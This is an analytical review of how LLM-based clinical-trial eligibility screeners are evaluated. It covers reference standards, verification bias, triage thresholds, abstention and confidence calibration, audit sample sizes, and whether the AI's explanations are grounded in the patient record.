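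It is less clear how much human checking supports these rates. If they were simple counts from the 100 pairs that coordinators reviewed, only about 20 of those pairs would be eligible, and a single miss would lower sensitivity to 95%, making a figure of 98.7% impossible. Either the team calculated the rates over all 820 pairs, most of which no coordinator had reviewed, or it scaled up the results from the sample. If it used all 820 pairs, the standard must rest partly on past enrolment, with the gaps described above. If it scaled up the sample, the sensitivity depends on however many eligible pairs were among the 100.

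The team also reported a kappa of 0.68 between TRIAGE and the coordinators at the 0.40 threshold. This is lower than the kappa of about 0.82 that results from a sensitivity of 78.3% and a specificity of 98.5% with a fifth of pairs eligible. The team may have calculated kappa on a different set of pairs, or with finer categories than eligible and ineligible.

Advocate Health, the hospital group where the study took place, reported the results as 94% agreement with clinical reviewers. That figure is for single criteria, after the second look, and does little to show how many patients the system misses. In VJOncology's *Validation of an AI-enabled clinical trial matching solution in cancer patients* (2026), Patel says that about nine in ten patients the system marks as eligible really are. This holds for the test set, but if only 5% of pairs were eligible, the share would be about 73% at the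 0.40 threshold and 68% at 0.13.

The study was also not independent, since Patel describes the system as jointly developed with Lind, a startup that sells it. *Enhancing clinical trial screening with a comprehensive large language model platform*, a separate conference abstract by Patel, Maher and colleagues, discloses that seven of its authors are both employees and shareholders of Lind.

### Checking the patients the AI rejected

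A study has verification bias when the AI's verdict affects which cases people check. This usually happens because they check only the patients the AI flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, researchers who read only the 95 flagged charts would miss the 2.5 eligible patients among the 905 rejected, and would calculate a sensitivity of 100% from the charts they had read.

Researchers can correct for this by checking a random sample of the rejected charts, as they did at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes a test of Dyania Health's Synapsis AI on a trial of a drug for transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. The researchers first selected 1,476 patients with diagnosis codes related to amyloid disease. Synapsis AI then assessed 32 criteria,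 10 from coded data alone and the rest wholly or partly from text.

The system proposed 46 patients. Four were complete matches, and the other 42 had one or two criteria that were borderline or lacked information. A study investigator reviewed all 46, accepted 43, and attributed the three rejections to errors by the language model. The investigator knew the AI had proposed these patients, so the review was not blinded. The team could recruit 30 of the 43 at once. The other 13 had borderline results or reasons outside the protocol for not taking part, such as advanced dementia.

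Physicians also reviewed a random 200 of the patients whom the system had rejected, and agreed with 198 of the rejections. Cleveland Clinic reports this as a negative predictive value of 99%. The figure sounds nearly perfect, but the system rejected 1,446 patients by the published count, and 1% of them is about 14. If the two wrongly rejected patients were as suitable as the 43 whom the investigator accepted, the system's sensitivity was

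43 / (43 + 14) ≈ 75%.

Even this estimate is rough, because it depends on two patients. The true share of wrong rejections could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, which would mean 4 to 52 missed patients and a sensitivity from 92% down to 45%. On the central estimate, a program that rejected everyone would have had a negative predictive value of 96%.

Narrowing the range requires checking many more charts. To be 95% sure that fewer than three of 905 rejected patients were eligible, a team must check about 570 of their charts and find nobody eligible. Such a check doesn't cover patients who never reached the AI. At the Cleveland Clinic, patients without an amyloid-related code were excluded before Synapsis AI read any notes.

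The study's main result was that the AI answered 96.2% of questions correctly (7,409 of 7,700), with 77 questions about each of 100 randomly chosen patients. Borfitz (2026), in *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials*, reports that outside physicians provided the comparison. The AI got about three questions wrong per patient on average, and it answered every question correctly for only 12 of the 100. If its errors had been independent, about five patients would have had a perfect set, so the errors clustered in some patients. The 96.2% doesn't measure how many eligibility decisions were right, because one wrong answer about a decisive criterion can exclude a patient, while several wrong answers about someone who is plainly ineligible may change nothing.

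Cleveland Clinic has invested in Dyania Health and may profit from sales of the system, according to the clinic's *AI-Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026).

### Human screeners on the same cases

In a study published in 2024, Unlu and colleagues compared RECTIFIER, the heart failure system, with trained study staff on the same cases. According to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for the staff. The two were about equally good at finding eligible patients, but the staff accepted about 16% of the ineligible ones and RECTIFIER about 6%.

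RECTIFIER was right for 97.9% of patients and the staff for 91.7% on one criterion singled out in the review, whether the patient had symptoms of heart failure. Doctors describe symptoms in notes, and a reader has to piece the information together, so this is encouraging evidence for using language models on free text. The evidence comes from a single trial with 13 criteria, far fewer than most cancer trials have.

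In San Antonio, the human screener missed more eligible patients than the system did, but made one false inclusion, compared with the system's three. Syed and colleagues think screeners tend to exclude borderline cases when they are short of time and unsure. Their comparison left out patients with low scores from the system, which could have hidden some eligible ones, but the reference verdicts for the whole group show that the comparison included all 11 eligible patients.

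Physicians also did better on average than ChatGPT-4.0 in *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, which compares them on 124 cases registered for a breast cancer tumour board. Nineteen of the cases involved a patient who was suitable for at least one trial. The model recognised unsuitable patients well, with specificities between 83.2% and 95.7%. Its sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the trial, and it failed completely on trials of treatment before surgery. The physicians' performance also varied widely and was particularly poor on one trial.

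Of the 19 suitable patients, 18 were each recognised by at least one physician. A group of doctors can therefore find nearly everyone even when individual doctors miss many. The choice of human comparison matters because a system may do better than one hurried screener and still fall well short of two careful reviewers with a third to settle disputes.

These figures do not apply to people working with the AI's help or to triage workflows such as MSK-MATCH. In the randomised evaluation that Winship Cancer Institute describes, people helped by AI were more accurate than either people or AI alone. MSK-MATCH's overall accuracy includes the verdicts of its human reviewers.

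### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The four tests whose reference standards are described above differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| Test | What the AI read | Who set the standard | Share eligible | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANCR-AI | One tumour board report per patient | Two oncologists, with a third for disputes | 53% | 83% to 92% | 92% to 93% |
| TRIAGE, threshold 0.40 | Full records over time | Coordinators for 100 pairs; past enrolment | About 20% | 78% | 98.5% |
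| San Antonio | Progress notes from one year | Two reviewers, with the patients' doctor for disputes | 7% | 82% | 98% |
| Synapsis AI | Coded data and notes | Investigator for 46 matches; physicians for 200 rejections | About 4% | About 75% (estimate) | Above 99% (estimate) |

The table does not show that Mistral 7B is better than TRIAGE, because the two were tested on different tasks. PANCR-AI did not require finding laboratory values and resolved every doubt in favor of eligibility, while TRIAGE had to process whole records and complete protocols. Mistral 7B's sensitivity was 92% in PANCR-AI and 82% in San Antonio, but San Antonio had so few eligible patients that the difference could easily be due to chance.

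Even a single system's score depends on which patients are in the test. In San Antonio, the system wrongly included three patients, which gives a specificity of 97.8% among all the ineligible patients but 93.2% among the 44 in the smaller comparison. The second figure is lower because the researchers had left out the patients who were easiest for the system to reject.

Synthetic descriptions differ from hospital records in content as well as length. Their writers choose which facts to include, and each fact usually appears once. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* cites a study by Rule and colleagues in which 70% of the text in real outpatient notes came from templates or earlier notes. A sentence about current radiotherapy can therefore stay in the record long after the treatment has ended. The paper also cites a survey of more than 22,000 patients, in which 21%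 said they had found an error in their notes, and 42% of those considered it serious.

The original 2024 version of TrialGPT started from a clinician's summary or case description and looked for trials that might suit that one patient. Syed and colleagues instead had to search many patients' notes to find matches for one trial. Because the input, the task and the underlying model all changed, their 82% sensitivity cannot show whether TrialGPT had improved or worsened since 2024. Morrison and colleagues found only two studies that used data from ongoing randomised trials, and they recommend testing on private records as well as public benchmarks.

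*Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies and combined their results by task. For tools that screen patients directly, the pooled sensitivity was 91%, with a confidence interval of 84% to 95%. The pooled area under the curve was 0.79. This is the probability that a randomly chosen eligible patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ineligible one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is modest for tools with 91% sensitivity and suggests that many of them accept a lot of ineligible patients, although the two averages may come from different studies.

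The pooled figures are also weak evidence about today's language models. Yin and colleagues' literature search ended in June 2024, and 72.5% of the studies used general machine learning. Some of the screening tools used questionnaires or medical images. Fewer than half of the studies applied their tool to an actual trial, and 77% were retrospective. Pooled sensitivity was only 70% (interval 52% to 84%) for tools that identify groups of potentially suitable patients, a task close to screening. The review's 92% figure for "classification" measures how well tools sort protocol criteria into categories, not how well they judge patients.

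A hospital choosing between systems can avoid most of these problems by running them on the same sample of its own records, with several of its own trials and one stated rule for handling missing information. Several trials are needed because performance on one may not carry over to the next; ChatGPT-4.0's ranged from 0% to 100%. The sample also needs many more eligible patients than the 11 in San Antonio.

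## How does the system decide which cases a person must review?

A triage system needs a signal of doubt, such as an "unknown" label or a low confidence score, and a threshold for how much doubt sends a case to a person. Setting the threshold too low makes staff read nearly every chart, while setting it too high lets the AI close cases that a person would have decided differently.

### What the MSK-MATCH results imply

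MSK-MATCH, a system from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, combines a large language model with a curated knowledge base on cancer trials. It retrieves passages from the patient's record to support each prediction. Rosenthal and colleagues ran it on past records for six breast cancer trials, using 88,518 documents from 731 patients, or about 121 per patient. The system resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and sent the other 38.1% to a person.

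The whole workflow, including the reviewers' verdicts, had an accuracy of 98.6%, a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%. According to the study's abstract, it performed at least as well as staff alone and the AI alone. The abstract does not give figures for either comparison or describe the rule for sending cases to reviewers, so it is unclear how much the workflow gained from combining staff and the AI.

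The error rate of any triage workflow is a weighted average:

workflow error = coverage × error among automatic cases + (1 − coverage) × error among reviewed cases.

For MSK-MATCH, the workflow error is 1.4% and the coverage is 61.9%. If the reviewers made no mistakes, all the errors were in the automatic cases, and the AI was wrong on 0.014 / 0.619, or about 2.3%, of them. If the reviewers did make mistakes, the AI made fewer:

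| Error among reviewed cases | Error among automatic cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 3.7% | 0% |

The automatic decisions were therefore wrong at most about 2.3% of the time, if the accuracy figure and the split cover the same cases. They may not, because the abstract describes the accuracy as "patient-level", while the split probably counts patient-trial pairs, since no whole number of patients out of 731 comes to 61.9%. But "patient-level" may only mean that the researchers scored whole verdicts rather than single criteria, in which case the calculation holds.

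By the same formula, the reviewers were wrong on at most 3.7% of the cases they received, which is low for cases the system had set aside as unclear. In the RECTIFIER study, trained staff working without AI accepted about 16% of ineligible patients. But cases the system sets aside may still be easy for a coordinator, and the MSK-MATCH reviewers also had the AI's explanations.

Sending a case to a reviewer reduces errors only if the reviewer is more likely than the AI to get it right. Suppose an AI closes 60% of cases and gets 2% of them wrong, while reviewers get 5% of the rest wrong. The overall error rate is 3.2%. The hospital then sends reviewers another 20% of all cases, on which the AI had been wrong 4% of the time. Reviewers now read 50% more charts, and if they get 5% of the added cases wrong too, the overall error rate rises to 3.4%.

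An average can also hide a higher error rate among eligible patients. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 200 of them eligible, a workflow with MSK-MATCH's coverage and sensitivity would decide 619 cases automatically and miss about three eligible patients. If the automatic cases included only 50 eligible patients, and all three misses were among them, the AI would have wrongly closed 6% of the eligible cases it decided alone.

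### "Unknown" labels

A system can send a case to a person whenever the model labels a criterion "unknown". *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a tool for radiation oncologists that lists the trials a patient might enter and sorts each trial's criteria into "Met", "Unknown" and "Not Applicable". The doctor can quickly see which facts are missing.

Sending every case with an unknown criterion to a person would create a lot of work. If a trial has 20 criteria, and each has an independent 5% chance of being unknown, 64% of patients will have at least one unknown criterion. A system can shorten the list by first closing cases where the patient clearly fails a criterion, since those patients are ineligible whatever the missing facts are. Kern cites studies of earlier matching systems in which 20% to 25% of prescreened patients could not be classified because their data were incomplete or ambiguous.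 Kern adds that published accuracy figures largely exclude such patients, which makes the systems look more accurate than they would if every patient were counted.

The system would probably send Anna's case to a coordinator because nobody recorded her performance status score. Her outdated HER2 result might not trigger a review, because the label signals missing information and the result is still in the record.

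The label is also useful only if the model applies it when it should, and tests on medical exam questions suggest that models often fail to. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from two collections, one based on medical licensing exams and the other on clinical reasoning. They had a language model remove details needed for the answer and added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged a subset of the altered questions and considered abstention appropriate for 77.55% of them. The tested model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where the annotators thought it should, although 71.43% of its abstentions were right.

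These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 49 questions, where the model should have abstained on 38 but abstained on only seven, five of them correctly. With so few questions, the model's true rate of abstaining when appropriate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, which is still poor. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little. Giving models the option to abstain made them more uncertain than removing essential facts did, so screening prompts should at least include an explicit "unknown" label.

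In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from each question and added the option "I abstain", so abstaining was the only right choice. The models almost never chose it.

A model can express doubt more easily in eligibility screening than in an exam, because the prompt can define "unknown" and require a quotation for every other label. Experts who checked TrialMatchAI's labels accepted 94.2% of the "unclear" ones for inclusion criteria. Like the 71.43%, this figure covers only cases where the model expressed doubt, so it doesn't measure how many other labels should have been "unclear".

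How often a system defers to a person also depends heavily on the model. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three recent models on 50 synthetic patients, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence for each patient. At every stage, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for another fact or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence, they still differed on 37 of the 50 patients. At that stage, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information on half of the 50 patients, although none was left, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis for 92%.

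The models ran under different conditions, because the researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.6 Terra and left the other two at their default settings. The researchers also had no correct action to compare with, so the differences do not show which model was too cautious. But they do mean that coverage may change a great deal if a hospital replaces its model and keeps the same instructions.

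### Confidence scores

The developer can also have the model give a confidence score with each verdict and send low-scoring cases to a person. The score is useful for routing if wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores than right ones. Estimating how many errors remain also requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Models tend to report high confidence in nearly all their decisions. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate from 0 to 10 how likely a clinician was to agree with each of its decisions about patients' treatment histories. It gave 96% of them a score of 8 or more. Because the scores were so similar, a patient's combined score mostly reflected how many decisions the history required. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's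 College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would make a recommendation for a kind of patient absent from its training data with the same numerical confidence it gave a textbook case.

Low confidence scores can still give some indication of where errors are. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a check of facts that a language model had extracted from trial protocols. Reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 items in a random sample of the others. All the errors they found were in the low-confidence group, but with samples this small, that would happen by chance about one time in twelve even if the scores were unrelated to accuracy.

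A score that works well on average may work badly for some patients. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of models' uncertainty varied with the medical specialty and the type of question. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstaining on low confidence can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small. These findings are a reason to check trial-screening scores separately for each trial, and for rare tumour types within it.

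### Disagreement between runs or models

A language model's output is usually somewhat random, so a developer can run the same case several times and treat different verdicts as a sign of uncertainty. The developer can also run the case through two different models and send it to a person when the models' verdicts differ.

Having a person review only the cases on which two models disagree works better when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gets 8% of cases wrong. If the errors are independent, the models agree on 85% of cases, and only 0.75% of those shared verdicts are wrong. If each model also makes half of the other's errors, they agree on 92% of cases, and 4.3% of the shared verdicts are wrong. A manager who tracked only the share of cases decided automatically would prefer the second pair, although its automatic decisions are nearly six times as likely to be wrong.

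Models are likely to make the same errors when they read the same text. If retrieval finds only Anna's 2021 biopsy, two models will both classify her as HER2-negative, and so will ten runs of one model. Disagreement is more useful for criteria that require interpretation. One run might accept "back at her desk half days" as evidence of a performance status of 1, while another might require a recorded score. Catching retrieval errors requires giving the runs different text, for example by giving one model the whole record and the other only the retrieved passages.

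### Error estimates from reviewed cases

To choose cases for review, a system can count how often people have overturned its earlier decisions in similar cases, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. Oni and colleagues at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb call their version evidence-calibrated selection. They applied it to the task of dividing the treatment histories of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, into lines of therapy, which are successive courses of treatment numbered first, second and so on. They did not test it on trial eligibility, but the task resembles a hard eligibility criterion because trials often limit how many lines a patient may already have had.

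Each time a patient's drugs change, the model decides whether a new line has begun. The software groups similar changes into patterns, such as "same drugs again after a pause". If clinicians have reviewed *n* changes in a pattern and judged *a* of them to be new lines, the software estimates the chance of a new line as

*r* = (*a* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This gives a starting guess, π, for the chance that the model's decision is wrong. If the model decided that a new line had begun, π = 1 − *r*, and if it decided the opposite, π = *r*. The software then looks at the same kind of decision within the pattern. If clinicians have checked *m* such decisions and overturned *e* of them, the estimated chance of error is

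*p* = (*e* + 4π) / (*m* + 4).

The starting guess counts as much as four reviewed decisions, so it dominates at first and matters less as reviews accumulate.

Suppose clinicians have reviewed 20 changes in a pattern and judged 18 to be new lines, which gives *r* = 19/22, or 0.86. The model had classified 16 of the 20 changes as new lines, and clinicians overturned one of those decisions. The next time the model classifies a change in this pattern as a new line, its estimated chance of error is (1 + 4 × 0.14) / 20, or about 8%. The model had classified the other four changes as continuations of the old line, and clinicians overturned three. The next such decision has an estimated chance of error of (3 + 4 × 0.86) / 8, or about 81%, so the patient goes to the front of the queue.

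The software scores each patient by multiplying the probabilities that each decision about that patient is right. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores. The software then updates its counts and adds the new verdicts to the model's prompt as examples, and the cycle repeats. Adding up the unreviewed patients' chances of error and dividing by the number of patients in the whole group gives a running estimate of the share who still have a mistake.

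Oni and colleagues simulated this process with 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already divided into lines. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 patients and measured how many a clinician had to review before no more than 5% of the group had an uncorrected mistake:

| Method of choosing patients for review | Share reviewed to reach 5% error | Unreviewed patients with no mistake after 28% reviewed |
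|---|---|---|
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| The model's own confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| Random choice | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 93.6% |

Past verdicts were a much better guide to which cases needed review than the model's confidence, and evidence-calibrated selection needed less review in all 100 groups. The method works because the errors were concentrated in certain types of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of all changes but only 5.4% of the errors, while changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of changes and 34% of errors. Transplant cases are error-prone because the correct answer depends on why the patient had the transplant, which records often leave out.

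The 5% error rate is for the whole group, including the patients whom clinicians reviewed. Reviewed cases were counted as correct, so all the errors were among the 55.4% of cases decided automatically, and about 9% of those were wrong. The limit for MSK-MATCH is 2.3%, though for a different task. A hospital that wanted at most 2% of its automatic cases to be wrong would have to review far more than 44.6% of patients with this method.

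A hospital also could not stop reviewing at 44.6%, because it would not know that the true error had reached 5%. It would have to rely on the running estimate, which was cautious. With evidence-calibrated selection, the estimate fell to 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of the patients (the median across the groups), when the true error was already 2.1%. With selection by the model's own confidence, clinicians had to review 84% before the estimate reached 5%. These workload figures are more realistic, and they still favour evidence-calibrated selection.

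The simulation was easier than screening in one respect. Trained staff had already organised the treatments and dates into lists, so the model did not have to find them in a hundred documents. A version for eligibility would need its own patterns, such as "HER2 status when the record contains more than one biopsy". If coordinators had often overturned the model's verdicts on cases that fit that pattern, Anna's chart would go to a coordinator even though the model was sure. However, no pattern would help if the software had missed the second biopsy.

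### Choosing the threshold

Every score needs a cut-off, and a cut-off chosen because it worked well on past cases usually does worse on new ones. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin to the cut-off to allow for this. They developed the method for general question answering, and it works with any score.

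The team first collects a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers that were not used to build the system. It fixes the highest acceptable error rate for cases closed without human review and a short list of possible thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the cases the system would have closed, *n*, and how many of those were wrong, *k*. It then calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with these counts. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases is γ, a small number the team chooses. The team then picks the threshold that closes the most cases while keeping the bound within the acceptable rate.

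Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 calibration cases, accepts an error rate of 3% among automatic cases, and wants to be 95% sure of meeting it. It tests five thresholds. Each is another chance to be fooled by luck, so the hospital divides the 5% risk by five and uses γ = 0.01:

| Cases closed | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 450 | 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
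| 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 750 | 15 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The hospital should choose the threshold that closes 600 cases. Closing 750 looks acceptable from the observed rate of 2.0%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. Dong and Shinnou also give a simpler bound,

*k*/*n* + √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*),

which is much more cautious. For the 600 cases it gives 7.2%, and no threshold in the table would pass.

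Dong and Shinnou's proof of their guarantee depends on dividing the risk among the thresholds. The step-by-step algorithm in their paper omits this division and treats every score in the calibration set as a possible threshold, so a team that copies the algorithm loses the guarantee.

The method controls only the kind of error that the team counts. If 30 of the 600 closed cases were eligible patients and all six errors were false exclusions, the system would have rejected a fifth of the eligible patients while easily meeting the 3% target. A team can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for "eligible" and "ineligible" verdicts, or by sending every "eligible" verdict to a person and counting how many eligible patients the system rejects. Either approach requires a calibration set with many eligible patients.

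The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. This fails whenever a new trial opens, and it may fail when doctors adopt a new note template or the developer updates the model. *OmniMed-Jev* cites research showing that the guarantees of conformal prediction, a related family of methods, were weaker than they appeared when clinical data changed. A hospital therefore needs calibration cases for each new trial, and reviewing every case is the safe choice until it has them.

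### Auditing the closed cases

Once the system is running, nobody reviews the cases it closes unless someone audits them. In an audit, a person reads the charts from a random sample of these cases, ideally without knowing the AI's decision.

Suppose that the auditors read 300 charts and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of 300 correct cases in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* cases without an error, the upper limit is

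1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

One error in the 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%. To confirm that a system like MSK-MATCH gets no more than 2.3% of the cases it decides automatically wrong, auditors would have to read about 130 charts and find no errors. All 24 random items in the check of protocol extraction were correct, but a sample that small shows only that the error rate was below about 12%.

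Even with a limit of 1%, a hospital that closes 5,000 cases a year could close up to 50 of them wrongly. The limit is also an average over all closed cases. If the 300 charts come equally from six trials, finding no errors in one trial's 50 charts puts the limit for that trial at 5.8%. The AI could therefore be handling one protocol badly even if the overall audit looks excellent.

The sample has to be random to measure the overall error rate. Reviewing the automatic cases with the lowest confidence is a good way to find mistakes, but it will miss cases where the model was wrong with high confidence, such as Anna's rejection on the basis of an old biopsy. The protocol extraction team sensibly did both checks, but its random sample should have been several times larger.

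### Asking the doctor for the missing fact

Most triage systems hand an unclear case to a coordinator, who may find that the record doesn't contain the answer. Kern's TrialTriage instead emails the investigator to ask for it. Kern looked at published descriptions of six earlier matching and prescreening systems and found none that automatically resolved unclear cases within the workflow.

TrialTriage checks seven criteria for an invented trial in pancreatic cancer: the diagnosis, age, performance status and four blood tests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracts the seven values from the patient's description. Ordinary software compares them with fixed limits and classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. For an ambiguous case, TrialTriage emails the investigator a list of the missing facts. The model checks whether the reply contains usable information and passes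 any new values to the software, which classifies the patient again. If the investigator doesn't answer within 24 hours, TrialTriage sends a reminder, and after 48 hours it refers the case for manual review. The investigator approves all final classifications.

This would suit Anna, whose performance status is described only in words. TrialTriage treats such descriptions as ambiguous, so it would ask her doctor for a score, which the doctor could give in one line. One of the five clinicians who classified the same test cases by hand marked a patient like her as eligible, and Kern counted this as an error because the instructions required a number. In two other errors in the sample, reviewers overlooked the age limit of 80 and accepted a patient of 83. Software that applies fixed rules does not make that mistake if it has the right age.

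TrialTriage's classifications agreed with the answer key in all 90 synthetic cases. Kern gives a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 100%, which applies only to cases of the same kind. Each synthetic case was two or three sentences long, and the language models that wrote them had the seven criteria in their instructions. TrialTriage had little to search for and no outdated or contradictory information to resolve.

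The 90 cases were not an independent test either. On the 30 cases written by Grok 4, TrialTriage at first disagreed with the answer key more than half the time because it recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", which the protocol treats as the same disease. Kern added the second term and counted the results after the change. The correction was reasonable, but one ordinary missing synonym had made the system fail on most of a new set of cases. Real notes contain many more synonyms, as well as abbreviations and misspellings, and nobody will have added them all beforehand.

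Kern tested the email exchange on only six cases and played the investigator himself. He supplied the missing facts for four patients, whom TrialTriage then classified as eligible, and replied to the other two emails that he had no information, so those cases stayed ambiguous. Every reply arrived within 24 hours, so the test never triggered the reminder. Busy doctors may answer late or not at all, and patients may start another treatment in the meantime. In a study Kern cites, 20% of patients had done so before anyone was notified about a trial, when processing took 48 hours after a scan showed that their cancer had progressed. TrialTriage can also wait 48 hours for a reply.

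A reply also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. When Qwen requested another fact, Yang and Wu compared the results of supplying that fact with those of supplying one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the requested fact and 57% after a random one, but those diagnoses were correct 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. TrialTriage is less prone to this problem because fixed rules determine which facts are missing and how to use the answers. However, it has so far applied only seven rules, and Kern notes that a typical early-phase cancer trial has 60 or more.

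## Are the AI's explanations true to the record and to its decision?

A triage system usually gives the coordinator reasons for the AI's verdict, with quotations from the patient's notes or links to them. An explanation has grounding if passages in the record support its claims. It has faithfulness if the stated reasons are the ones that determined the decision. Researchers test four properties separately, because an explanation can have one and lack another. In this table, each explanation of Anna's case passes the tests in the rows above its own:

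| Property | Usual test | Explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The quoted passage exists | Text matching | Quotes "ECOG 1", which appears nowhere in her notes |
| The passage supports the claim | A person or a second model compares the two | Quotes the 2021 biopsy to show that her cancer is HER2-negative now |
| The explanation covers the criteria that matter | A clinician compares it with the protocol | Accepts her with sound evidence on three criteria and omits radiotherapy |
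| The stated reason determined the decision | Change the fact and run the case again | Covers all four criteria and rejects her only for lack of a performance status score, but the model still rejects her after a doctor adds a score of 1 |

The quotation about the 2021 biopsy passes text matching because its words are in the record. In the support check, a checker who has only the claim and the quotation would probably accept it, but one who also has the April report would not.

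### Checking quotations and claims

Ordinary software can do text matching. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept a quotation if it matches the source character for character, differs only in capitals, symbols or formatting, or uses an ellipsis to mark words left out of the middle. They gave 14 language models 222 synthetic clinical questions with relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to back every claim with a verbatim quotation. Another model then judged whether the quotations supported each claim fully, partly or not at all.

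Eleven of the 14 models attached a real quotation to more than 90% of their claims. Full support was much rarer, as these four models show:

| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims at least partly supported | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

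Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but its quotations usually covered only part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims were correct according to the source, but the model had quoted too little. In Anna's case, the model might claim that she finished radiotherapy on 4 May but quote a sentence that mentions the radiotherapy without the date, so the coordinator would still have to open the letter.

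Guidelines are edited and seldom contradict themselves, but patient records contain outdated results and copied text. A check of whether the record supports a claim therefore needs to look beyond the passage the model quoted. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this. A language model splits a text about a patient into single claims. The software searches the patient's record for facts related to each claim and gives them to the model with their dates and note types. The model then labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

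In one example, an AI-written summary said a patient had a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the notes showed that doctors had inserted it for a procedure. The summary could have quoted a real, relevant passage about the tube and still given the wrong cause.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians judged every statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. VeriFact agreed with their combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%.

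These high figures depend on the many statements that were plainly supported. Among the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician considered unsupported, agreement was only 31% to 34%, so all three clinicians agreed on at most a third of them. Selecting statements that someone objected to necessarily lowers agreement. Even so, clinicians often disagree about the statements that a support check is supposed to catch, which limits how much a high score on this test can prove.

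A system can also avoid invented quotations by citing sentence numbers instead, as the original TrialGPT does. In *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three physicians mark the relevant sentences for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. Of the sentences TrialGPT cited, 90.1% were relevant, and it found 87.9% of the relevant sentences. It did about as well as the individual physicians, although the patients were synthetic and their descriptions short.

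### Clinicians' ratings of explanations

Early evaluations relied on clinicians' opinions of whole explanations. Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, asked two clinicians to rate 486 explanations that GPT-4 had written for decisions on single criteria. The records came from patients with diabetes at two Boston hospitals, and the 13 criteria belonged to an invented trial. The clinicians compared each explanation with the patient's record:

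| GPT-4's decision | Explanation correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong | 67% | 8% | 25% |

The paper's abstract gives the more flattering figures of 97% for right decisions and 75% for wrong ones, which include the partially correct explanations.

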